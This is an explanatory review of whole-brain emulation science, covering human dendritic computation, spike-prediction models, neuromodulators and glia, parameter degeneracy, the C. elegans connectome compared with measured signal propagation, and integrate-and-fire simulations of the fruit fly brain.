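### Dendrites in human neurons

Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat neurons. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. In the pyramidal cells of layers 2 and 3, they found a kind of dendritic calcium spike that, unlike ordinary spikes, was largest when the input just reached threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger.

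Such a dendrite can respond to input X alone or input Y alone but not to both together, an operation called XOR (exclusive or). A point neuron that only adds up its inputs can't compute XOR. Suppose X adds x to the voltage and Y adds y. If the neuron fires for either input alone, both x and y must exceed the threshold, so their sum exceeds it too and the neuron also fires when both inputs arrive together.

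Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describe how the parts of a pyramidal neuron could work together. The upper dendrite does something like XOR, other branches fire local spikes only when enough inputs coincide (AND), and the cell body fires when any of several dendritic inputs is strong enough (OR). In their review, a model of a human layer 2/3 cell could sustain about 25 separate NMDA-driven dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 in a model of a rat cell. Deep networks also copied the human model less accurately than the rat one.

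Simple units can still reproduce dendritic computation if there are enough of them. For example, two point neurons can together compute XOR if one fires only when both inputs arrive and then inhibits the other. But a neuron-level emulation has only one unit per biological neuron, so that unit must be complex enough to do the computation alone.

It's also unclear how often living brains use these abilities. Gidon and colleagues worked on slices and showed the classification in a model, and Beniaguev and colleagues drove their cell with random input. In a working cortex, a neuron's dendrites might approximately add up their inputs most of the time.

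### Predicting the spikes of real cells

Simple models do surprisingly well at predicting recorded spikes. Gerstner and Naud (2009), in *How good are neuron models*, report on a competition in which entrants received 38 seconds of recordings from a cell and had to predict its spikes over the next 22 seconds, given the current injected by an electrode. The winner, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold, predicted 59.6% of the spike times of a pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an inhibitory neuron. In another test, a threshold model used the known input to a neuron in the relay station between the eye and the cortex of a living brain, and predicted 90.5% of its spikes.

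A neuron that receives the same current twice doesn't fire identically both times, so no model could score 100%. Gerstner and Naud conclude that threshold models with adaptation, meaning that the neuron becomes less likely to fire again after each spike, predict all the predictable spikes in tasks like these. One task added a second electrode 600 to 700 micrometres out along the dendrite, and a threshold model with two extra equations for the dendrite won it.

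Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, did this on a much larger scale. They fitted a family of five models to neurons from the visual cortex of mice and tested them on a noisy current they had not used for fitting. The last column below shows the share of the variation in spike times that each model explained, at a resolution of 10 milliseconds.

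| Model | Changing numbers per cell | Cells fitted | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic integrate-and-fire | 1 | 645 | 70.2% |
| Adds a realistic reset, and a threshold that rises after each spike | 2 | 254 | 67.7% |
| Basic model plus slow currents after each spike | 3 | 645 | 72.4% |
| Combines the previous two | 4 | 254 | 75.9% |
| Also lets the threshold shift with the voltage | 5 | 253 | 77.6% |

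The rows cover different sets of cells, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the basic model achieves most of the performance, and adding four more variables improves it by only about seven percentage points. Pozzorini, Mensi and colleagues (2015), in *Automated High-Throughput Characterization of Single Neurons by Means of Simplified Spiking Models*, likewise found that a generalised integrate-and-fire model fitted to limited data could predict spikes and voltages in several cell types.

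This is compatible with the work on deep networks because the two kinds of experiment test different parts of the cell. Teeter and colleagues injected current at the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, while Beniaguev and colleagues sent input through synapses all over the dendritic tree. The mechanism that turns current into spikes therefore seems to be simple, and most of the difficulty lies in how the dendrites turn thousands of synaptic events into that current. An emulation has to get both right, but the spike-prediction scores from current injection test only the simpler mechanism.

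More detail also doesn't guarantee a better match to a real cell. Nobody entered a detailed model in the 2009 competition, and Gerstner and Naud suggest this may be because the parameters are so hard to tune. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* later tested detailed models on the kind of noisy current used in the competition. The models performed "relatively well" on spike timing, but some that had closely fitted their training data predicted the spikes in this test poorly.

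In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with detailed models of 37 human inhibitory neurons of three types and trained a fast network for each type to imitate the models. The networks' spike counts differed from the detailed models' by 12 to 19%, while the detailed models' counts differed from recordings of the real cells by 35 to 50%. The comparison is rough because there were only one or two recordings per cell, but they conclude that improving the detailed models may matter as much as copying them more accurately.

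The same caution applies to the layer 5 cell. The score of 0.991 measures how closely the network matches a simulation of a rat neuron, and the network's depth measures how complicated that simulation is. The real cell could be more or less complicated than the simulation.

### Biology that the wiring leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues describe which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central unresolved question. They list gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators among the details whose importance scientists poorly understand. For each of the main details left out, at least one experiment has shown that it changes behaviour or computation.

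**Gap junctions.** Inhibitory cells in the cortex mostly lost their electrical coupling in mice that lacked connexin36, the protein from which many neurons build their gap junctions (Deans et al., 2001). The cells' synchronised activity also became weaker and spread less far. Gap junctions are hard to see in the images used to make most connectomes, but once a modeller knows where they are, they can represent each one with just a current proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells.

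**Neuromodulators.** Zhou and Palmiter (1995) bred mice whose dopamine neurons couldn't make dopamine. The neurons and their projections looked normal, but a few weeks after birth the mice stopped feeding and hardly moved. A daily dose of L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, made them active for brief periods, during which they ate and drank enough to grow. A map of the mice's wiring would have been little help in predicting that they would starve without treatment.

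**Neuropeptides.** Male meadow voles are promiscuous, unlike prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. Lim and colleagues (2004) used a virus to add receptors for the peptide vasopressin to part of male meadow voles' forebrains, and the males then showed a much stronger preference for their partners. In the worm *C. elegans*, peptides also carry signals between neurons that have no synapse between them.

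**Glia.** Larval zebrafish in virtual reality stop swimming for a while if their efforts don't seem to move them. Mu and colleagues (2019) found that calcium builds up in glial cells with each failed attempt until these cells suppress swimming. Lefton and colleagues (2025) found that noradrenaline weakens synapses in the mouse hippocampus by acting on glia. When they deleted its receptors from the glia, the synapses stopped responding to noradrenaline. The receptors on neurons were not needed for the effect.

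**Plasticity.** Nabavi and colleagues (2014) gave rats a foot shock while using light to stimulate the auditory fibres leading to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The rats learned to fear the stimulation. A pattern of light that weakens synapses then made the memory disappear, and a pattern that strengthens them brought it back.

The exact learning rule also matters. Many models change a synapse according to the order in which two cells spike, within a window of tens of milliseconds. Bittner and colleagues (2017) found a different rule in the hippocampus of mice. A single long-lasting electrical event in a cell's dendrites could make the cell fire from then on when the mouse was at a new location, by strengthening synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after the event. A model neuron without dendrites cannot produce this event, so the modeller has to add a substitute.

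**Storage inside cells.** Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained single Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They stimulated a cell's input fibres and then gave a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the second signal was due, although the input carried no information about timing and the researchers had blocked the nearby inhibitory cells. They concluded that the timing mechanism lies inside the cell.

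A neuron-level model can account for most of these findings with extra variables, such as a slowly accumulating glial signal that feeds back onto nearby neurons. Purkinje-cell timing could be one more number per cell, but reading that number from a dead brain is harder than adding it to the model. Synapse strength at least correlates with synapse size, which is visible in the images. Nobody knows which molecule, if any, stores the ferret's delay, so there is no known target to scan for. Nobody knows how much of a person's knowledge might be stored this way either, though most neuroscientists still expect most of it to be in the synapses.

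### Noise, and the effect of one extra spike

Neurons are noisy enough that an emulation does not have to reproduce their behavior exactly. Much of the noise comes from the synapses. Allen and Stevens (1994) found that more than half of the spikes arriving at individual synapses in the hippocampus produced no response. Firing itself is more reliable. When Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a cortical neuron, it spiked at the same times to within about a millisecond. With a constant current, the spike times drifted apart from one trial to the next.

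A model can use random numbers to simulate synapses' failures, but it needs the right failure rate, because a synapse that works a quarter of the time has, on average, a quarter of the effect of one that always works.

London and colleagues (2010) calculated that one extra spike in a single neuron, in the part of the rat's cortex that serves the whiskers, leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it contacts. Disturbances grow so quickly that the network can't repeat its activity exactly, and they estimated the resulting random variation in each cell's voltage at roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. They concluded that this cortex probably encodes information mainly in firing rates, unless it relies on large, fast, synchronised inputs.

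The deep network predicted the simulated layer 5 cell's voltage with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts, well inside that range. That meets Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for one cell, as long as the errors don't share a cause. Some of the errors measured against real cells probably do, because a model that predicts too few spikes for a whole type of inhibitory neuron makes the same mistake in every such cell.

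Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when an electrode stimulated the whisker area of the cortex, and then made a single neuron there fire a short burst. The rats responded slightly more often than on trials with no stimulation, by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely from cell to cell, and putative inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones. So one neuron can occasionally change a decision in animals trained to notice faint signals. An emulation could probably get a few scattered neurons wrong without noticeably changing behavior.

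### Many settings, one rhythm

A model can also reproduce a circuit's behaviour with the wrong parameters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, used a three-cell model to simulate the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, where groups of cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order. They ran more than 20 million versions with different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths. About a fifth produced something like the right rhythm, and around 450,000 matched the measurements from real animals on every criterion. Some of these matching versions had very different synapse strengths and ion-channel densities from one another.

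This is called degeneracy, and it seems to favour emulation. If hundreds of thousands of settings give the same rhythm, a modeller doesn't need to find the exact one the animal uses.

But a modeller who lacks measurements for a particular cell usually fills the gap with an average over similar cells, and that can fail. Golowasch and colleagues (2002) varied the strengths of five ion-channel currents in a model neuron and collected the versions that fired a single spike in each burst. When they built a model neuron from the average values of that collection, it fired three spikes per burst.

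For example, suppose a cell works properly only if two channel strengths multiply to 4. Cells with strengths of 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, both work. Averaging their strengths gives 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a cell with the average strengths doesn't work. The settings that work lie along a curve, and the average of points on a curve is usually off it.

*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) explains that different sets of channels make a neuron fire similarly when they provide the same amounts of fast and slow electrical feedback. A few such quantities are "stiff", meaning that small changes in them alter the firing, while the remaining combinations are "sloppy" and can vary widely. If that holds generally, a modeller needs only the stiff quantities for each cell.

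Data from real neurons support the same conclusion. Gerstner and Naud concluded from the competition that every neuron is different, so modellers have to tune the parameters for each one. Ghafourpour and colleagues used about 60 detailed models of each cell, each reproducing some of the cell's features, and note that interpolating between such models is unreliable. This is a problem for any emulation that takes its wiring from one brain and its cell properties from a catalogue of cell types.

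Two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can also behave differently under stress. When Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the stomach ganglia of crabs, the rhythm stayed orderly at temperatures the animals normally meet but broke down at high temperatures, in different ways in different animals. So a test in ordinary conditions can show only that a model's settings are among the many that work there, not that they are the right ones.

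Degeneracy also bears on whether the function has a simple structure. If behaviour depends on a few stiff combinations, the function a circuit computes could have a much shorter description than a full list of its parts. However, the stomach rhythm is a small, stereotyped case, and human behaviour may depend on far more of the details.

### Choosing the level of detail by testing

Linssen and Koene assume that someone will build whole-brain emulations and ask how the builders should decide what to include. Each extra mechanism requires more data, memory and computing time, and nobody can tell in advance whether those resources would be better used for, say, doubling the number of compartments or storing numbers more precisely. Linssen and Koene propose defining tests, measuring how closely the model's results match the original's, and choosing the settings that give the closest match with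 the resources available.

Some of the tests measure network activity: how often cells fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, how strongly cells' activity is correlated, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can catch numerical errors in the simulation as well as errors in the biological model. For example, time steps that are too long make neurons fire in synchrony when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

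Linssen and Koene also suggest giving the emulation tests that psychologists give to people, such as mazes, memory tasks, the Stroop test (naming the colour of the ink in which a different colour word is printed), questions about personal memories, and tests of professional skill. The results should match the original person's profile, including any weaknesses, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too.

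They concede that no agreed set of tests exists at either level and that nobody knows what score should count as a pass. Even passing a comprehensive set would be "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion". The work on degeneracy shows why, since a model could pass every test in ordinary conditions for the wrong reasons and then fail in other conditions.

Behavioural tests need a working emulation, but builders must choose what to scan before they have one. If the finished emulation can't form new memories, they may need a different scan of a brain that no longer exists. Comparisons between smaller models can help earlier. Billeh and colleagues (2020) built two versions of a model of mouse visual cortex with the same connections, one from detailed neurons and one from point neurons, and the two gave similar distributions of firing rates. This supports using point neurons to reproduce those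 distributions, which is a much weaker requirement than matching behaviour.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose using small animals to find out which details a model needs before anyone tries to model a mammal's brain. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from each individual worm, fish or fly. They add that passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters, so the experiments should also switch particular neurons on and off and check whether the model responds as the animal does.

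## The worm C. elegans: a complete wiring diagram compared with measured signals

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and biologists can recognise each of its 302 neurons from animal to animal. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of how these neurons connect. The work took 15 years, and they traced the fibres with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs. Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* recounts that scientists hoped to use the map to work out how each neuron affects the others, and so predict the worm's behaviour in any circumstances.

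Forty years later nobody can do this, so critics of emulation such as Stiefel and Brooks point to the worm. They argue that if a full map of 302 neurons isn't enough, the prospects for emulating a brain of 86 billion look poor.

As critics say, no model yet reproduces everything the worm does. A worm crawls, reverses and pauses, follows gradients of salt and temperature, sleeps, and learns to approach smells that it associates with food. When food disappears, it searches nearby with sharp turns and then ranges more widely. The models that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in September 2025 reproduce only particular behaviours, mostly crawling. *The embodied brain*, a review from January 2026, describes the main achievement of a prominent 2024 model as zigzag movement towards an attractor. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* calls the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural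 activity and behaviour "unresolved".

### What the map contains

White's team combined sections from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Their map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier attempts to fill the gap assumed that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Varshney and colleagues (2011) call this assumption unjustified in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Other teams have since mapped both sexes again and reconstructed about ten more brains.

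These newer maps differ from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. Since all these animals behave like normal worms, an emulation of a generic worm probably doesn't need any one animal's exact wiring, but its builders would need to know which differences are harmless.

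The images also don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, so modellers infer this from genes. *CeDNe*, a software framework for worm data, matches the transmitter that the sending neuron makes to the receptors on the receiving neuron. It found no match for 567 of 3,709 connections, about 15%.

### Activating one neuron at a time

The most direct check on the wiring diagram is *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers engineered worms whose neurons all contained one protein that activates the cell under light and another that glows brighter as calcium rises, as it does when a neuron is active. Coloured labels identified the neurons. Every 30 seconds, the researchers aimed a 0.3- or 0.5-second pulse of light at a single neuron while filming the activity of the others.

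They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of these neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Randi and colleagues call such pairs functionally connected. The signal could have taken any route between them, including through other neurons.

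Activating one neuron was more likely to produce a response in another if the two were directly connected, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between them in the wiring diagram grew. But in a large share of directly connected pairs, activating one neuron reliably had no measurable effect on the other. There were also strong responses between neurons that are barely connected.

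Signals travel along many paths at once, so Randi and colleagues needed a model to work out what the wiring predicts. They took connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. When they compared the model's predictions with the measured responses, R² was below 0, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons.

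Wrong connection strengths and signs could have caused the mismatch, so the researchers next fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding connections that the map lacks. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is stronger evidence against relying on wiring alone, because the model failed even with fitted strengths and signs. It isn't conclusive, since the fit also relied on simplifying assumptions about how neurons respond, which could be wrong.

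### Signals that bypass the synapses

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides and monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, from packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signals matched the wiring better than those of normal worms, though still poorly.

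For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the wiring-based model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in mutants. Their signals travelled about as fast as those of other pairs, some in less than a second. Peptides can therefore carry fast signals between neurons, as synapses do, as well as slowly change a neuron's sensitivity.

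The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the functional connections. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because their search missed pairs that communicate by both routes. But the match was still poor in the mutants, which suggests that peptides and monoamines don't account for the whole discrepancy.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the possible routes for peptides across the whole worm. A laboratory screen had tested 55,384 combinations of peptide and receptor and found 461 in which the peptide activates the receptor. The researchers kept the more sensitive combinations, which come from 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes, and looked up which neurons use those genes. They counted two neurons as linked if one makes the peptide, the other makes its receptor, and both have fibres in the same nerve bundle.

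By this rule, about 34% of all possible links between neurons exist, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only 5% of the peptide links join neurons that also share a synapse. About two thirds of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections join neurons that could also exchange peptides, so peptides might alter signalling there too. One pair of neuron types has 18 peptide and receptor combinations between them. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) had already mapped the monoamine network, which is star-shaped, with a few hub neurons signalling to many others.

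The peptide map is inferred from genes and chemistry, so it shows which neurons could signal to each other, not which ones do. Many of the possible links may act slowly, or only when the animal is hungry or asleep, and Randi's 30-second recordings of immobilised worms would miss them.

Peptides also complicate the question of whether the worm's brain has nested modules, because a group of neurons can be a module in its synaptic wiring but not in its signaling as a whole. The neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form an almost independent network if only synapses are counted. But every type of neuron there receives at least 90% of its incoming peptide links from outside the pharynx.

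These findings count against copying the wiring alone, but they don't show that a neuron-level model must fail. Randi and colleagues also built a model from their measurements, with one unit per neuron and nothing smaller. For each pair of neurons, it had a kernel, a curve that converts activity in one neuron into the later response of the other. It predicted which neurons tend to be active together in resting worms better than the wiring-based models did, and its predictions improved markedly when only six particular neurons drove the rest. This was a modest test because it covered correlations in immobilised worms, not behaviour.

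### Models of the whole worm

Attempts to simulate the worm go back to the early 1990s. Three projects illustrate how much modellers have had to guess:

| Model | Taken from measurements | Guessed or fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (from 2011) | wiring and a small subset of ion channels | other ion channels, inferred from related ones in other species | basic crawling |
| BAAIWorm (2024) | wiring, cell shapes, ion-channel data, electrical recordings from five neurons | properties of the remaining neurons and of the synapses | zigzag crawling towards an attractor |
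| Simeon and colleagues (2024) | calcium recordings from 284 worms | the whole network, by training | predicted neural activity, no behaviour |

OpenWorm is an open collaboration of volunteers and scientists. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe a simulation engine made of exchangeable modules, so that anyone can replace a part when better data arrive. The engine connects simulated neurons to a simulation of the worm's soft body moving through fluid. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't sense its own movement. Steering by smell and learning are still goals. The project's current design documents, in its *Master Reference List*, name Randi's recordings as the main data for checking the simulated whole-brain activity.

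BAAIWorm, by Zhao and colleagues, connects simulated neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses changes what the neurons do. It models 136 of the 302 neurons, dividing each into compartments shorter than two micrometres and using 14 types of ion channel, so it is far more detailed than a neuron-level model. The modellers adjusted the synapses until the network's correlations resembled those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they removed the synapses or gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the simulated worm crawled forward less well.

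*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, a model that uses the complete connectome and seven modules covering neurons, muscles, posture and feedback from the surroundings. Given suitable stimulation, the simulated worm crawls forwards and backwards, avoids things and turns. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a smaller model of only the neurons that control the direction of crawling, and compares it with the atlas by activating each model neuron in turn, as Randi did with real ones.

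Realistic movement is weak evidence that any of these models works like a worm. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) demonstrated this by connecting a model of the worm's wiring to a simulated fly. The model's neurons received sensory signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network, trained by trial and error, translated the model's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the trained network must have compensated for the unsuitable wiring.

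Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks that left out the body and most of the biology. They used the first half of each worm's recording for training and the second half for testing, where the best networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the training data cut the error of one type of network by about 36%. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

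### Insufficient wiring or missing measurements

The long failure to simulate the worm could mean that wiring isn't enough in principle, or that nobody has collected the other data a model needs. The evidence partly supports both explanations.

Randi's mutants and the neuron RID show that some signals take routes that no map of synapses contains. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, offers weaker evidence. He used the worm's wiring as a fixed network, trained only the layer that read out its activity, and tested it on several tasks. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better. This suggests that the wiring pattern has no general advantage for computing, but the worm's brain only has to control the worm, and it does so with its own synapse strengths, chemistry and body.

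The case for missing measurements is also strong. Biologists could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, nearly two decades after White's map. Modellers still lack basic electrical properties for most of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recordings that cover at least 90% of the neurons in the whole body. They also found no simulation that included neuropeptides, which Randi's results suggest is a serious omission. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026), which runs a worm model on a brain-inspired chip, still lists the lack of complete biological data among the central barriers to large-scale neural simulation.

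The worm results therefore show that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate a brain, though most advocates of emulation never claimed it was. Nobody has tested whether a neuron-level model with the right constants and learning rules would behave like the worm, because nobody has had those constants or rules. The results therefore neither support nor rule out that possibility.

Some of the difficulty may be specific to worms. Peptides can diffuse across a tiny animal quickly, but Randi and colleagues suggest that distance might limit their speed, strength or reach in larger brains. Most worm neurons also don't spike, so small fluctuations may matter more in them than in mammalian neurons.

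### A test that could settle it

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose systematically perturbing the worm's neurons, working out how each responds to its inputs, and simulating behaviour from the results. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project expects to need thousands of hours of experiments but has published no detailed numbers or budget.

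At Randi's pace of one stimulus every 30 seconds, activating each of the 302 neurons once would take about two and a half hours. If the microscope records every neuron at the same time, this covers all 90,902 ordered pairs. But neurons can combine their inputs in ways that activating one neuron at a time doesn't test. Activating every possible pair of neurons together once would take about 380 hours, and ten repeats would take about 3,800. Activating every possible group of three once would take more than four years of continuous work. A model would therefore have to predict the effects of most combinations from a sample.

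Averaging over many trials wouldn't be enough either. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial, so an averaged map misses how its responses change over seconds to minutes. The experiments would have to repeat the same stimuli in hungry, fed and recently trained worms.

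To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could fit several neuron-level models to the same data. One would contain only the synapses and gap junctions, with their strengths fitted, and another would add peptides and monoamines. The models would then predict the results of experiments left out of the fitting, such as silencing two neurons at once or taking away a worm's food. A model would pass if its errors were no larger than the differences between real worms.

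If the wiring-only model passed, poor measurements probably caused the earlier failures. If only the model with peptides and monoamines passed, the wiring would be insufficient, but one unit per neuron would be enough. If both failed, the researchers would have to check whether the errors were still shrinking as they added data. If the errors had levelled off while still large, that would suggest that a single unit can't represent something important inside the neuron, and the neuron-level claim would then have failed in an animal with only 302 neurons.

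## The fruit fly: simulations run directly from the wiring diagram

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models that use little besides its wiring have predicted a good deal of its biology. The worm's modellers lacked the constants that go with the wiring. Some fly modellers have guessed one set of constants for every neuron, run the simulation and compared the results with experiments. Flies suit this approach because biologists know what many of their cell types do. Switching on one type with light can make the fly extend its feeding tube, jump or walk backwards, depending on the type.

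### The fly connectomes

In 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. Software traced the fibres, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026).

That diagram stops at the neck. The neurons that drive a fly's legs are in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, so a model built from FlyWire alone can't walk. Two connectomes published in 2026 each cover the brain and cord of one animal. The Brain And Nerve Cord connectome (BANC) maps a female, and one from the Janelia research campus in the United States maps a male. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) turns BANC into a simulation with 172,433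 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. The neuron count includes 6,404 cells labeled in the connectome as glia or other non-neurons.

Synapse counts depend on the software that detects the synapses. In BANC, a typical Kenyon cell (a neuron in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells) has about 37 outgoing synaptic links, compared with about 200 in an earlier scan of a whole fly brain. Such differences affect any model that sets connection strengths from synapse counts.

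### One constant for 127,400 neurons

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents a very simple model of the whole FlyWire brain, in which all 127,400 neurons follow the same integrate-and-fire equation with the same constants.

They treated neurons as inhibitory if a program predicted from the electron-microscope images that they release GABA or glutamate, and all others as excitatory. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, 0.275 millivolts. They took the resting voltage, threshold and time constants from earlier work on flies and chose only the 0.275 themselves. They set it so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second brought MN9, a motor neuron for the feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

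Each neuron has two changing numbers, its voltage v and an incoming drive g, both in millivolts:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / 20 ms,  dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron spikes, g in each receiving neuron changes 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 times the number of synapses between them, rising if the connection is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. A neuron rests at a voltage v₀ of −52 millivolts and spikes when it reaches −45 millivolts. Its voltage then returns to v₀ and its own g returns to zero.

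How many synapses must act together to fire a resting cell? The gap to threshold is 7 millivolts, and dividing 7 by 0.275 suggests 26. That is wrong because each synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to g, not to v, and g has mostly faded before v can catch up. If n synapses act at the same instant, then t milliseconds later the voltage is above rest by

0.275 n × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) / 3 millivolts

The voltage change peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 16% of 0.275n millivolts, where n is the number of synapses, so each synapse contributes about 0.043 millivolts. Reaching threshold takes about 162 synapses, which agrees with the "roughly 160" that Minnick and colleagues give.

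Fewer synapses are enough if they keep firing. About 51 synapses, each active 100 times a second, hold the average voltage at threshold.

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on 12 brain-inspired computer chips. They report that most of its connections have fewer than 100 synapses. A single spike therefore seldom makes another neuron fire, and activity spreads only where several inputs arrive together or one input fires rapidly. Even when Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar neurons at 200 spikes a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded.

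### Checking the predictions in living flies

When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head, the MN9 motor neuron on the other side fired more strongly. This fits how real flies curve their feeding tube towards food.

They then tested 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. For each type, they used the model to predict whether activating it would fire MN9, then activated it with light in living flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to fire MN9 made the flies lift the feeding tube, as did 4 of the other 95. The predictions were therefore 95% correct, but answering "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 of the 106 types had this effect. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14 with one false positive.

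Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions of all kinds, and 91% agreed with experiment. Without the large screen the figure is 84%.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e help attract flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, would not fully block the response to strong sugar. Both predictions held in real flies.

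The simulation also succeeded on grooming, a more independent test because the researchers had tuned the constant on feeding. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, so both should excite it. In the simulation only the first group did so strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model suggests that three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody had yet tested this in flies.

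The failures also followed a pattern. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting an inactive neuron has no effect. In real flies, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting another cell that suppresses feeding. The model misses this effect because that other cell is already silent. The model also failed for a cell type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides in Usnea cells had the same effect as silencing them, so they probably signal with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

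Changing the constant by 30% in either direction reduced accuracy only to 85% or 88%. Making glutamate excitatory did more damage, since the bitter neurons no longer suppressed feeding and the false-positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. For these circuits, the model's accuracy depended more on the sign of each connection than on its exact strength.

Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, so they compare conditions, for example by testing whether adding a bitter taste lowers the response to sugar.

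### The same wiring can behave in different ways

Feeding and grooming pathways run mostly from the senses to the muscles. Small errors in the constants can matter much more in circuits with loops.

Suppose a neuron excites itself. The wiring diagram fixes the strength of this feedback at 0.9, in arbitrary units, but not the neuron's gain, a, which is how strongly it responds to its input. Without feedback, the neuron's activity would fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With feedback, the time constant becomes 20 / (1 − 0.9a) milliseconds. At a gain of 0.5 it is 36 milliseconds, so the activity soon fades. At a gain of 1 it is 200 milliseconds, long enough to act as a brief memory. At a gain of 1.2, the feedback outweighs the fading, and the activity grows until something else stops it. The wiring is identical in all three cases, but a recording of the neuron would quickly show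 which case applied.

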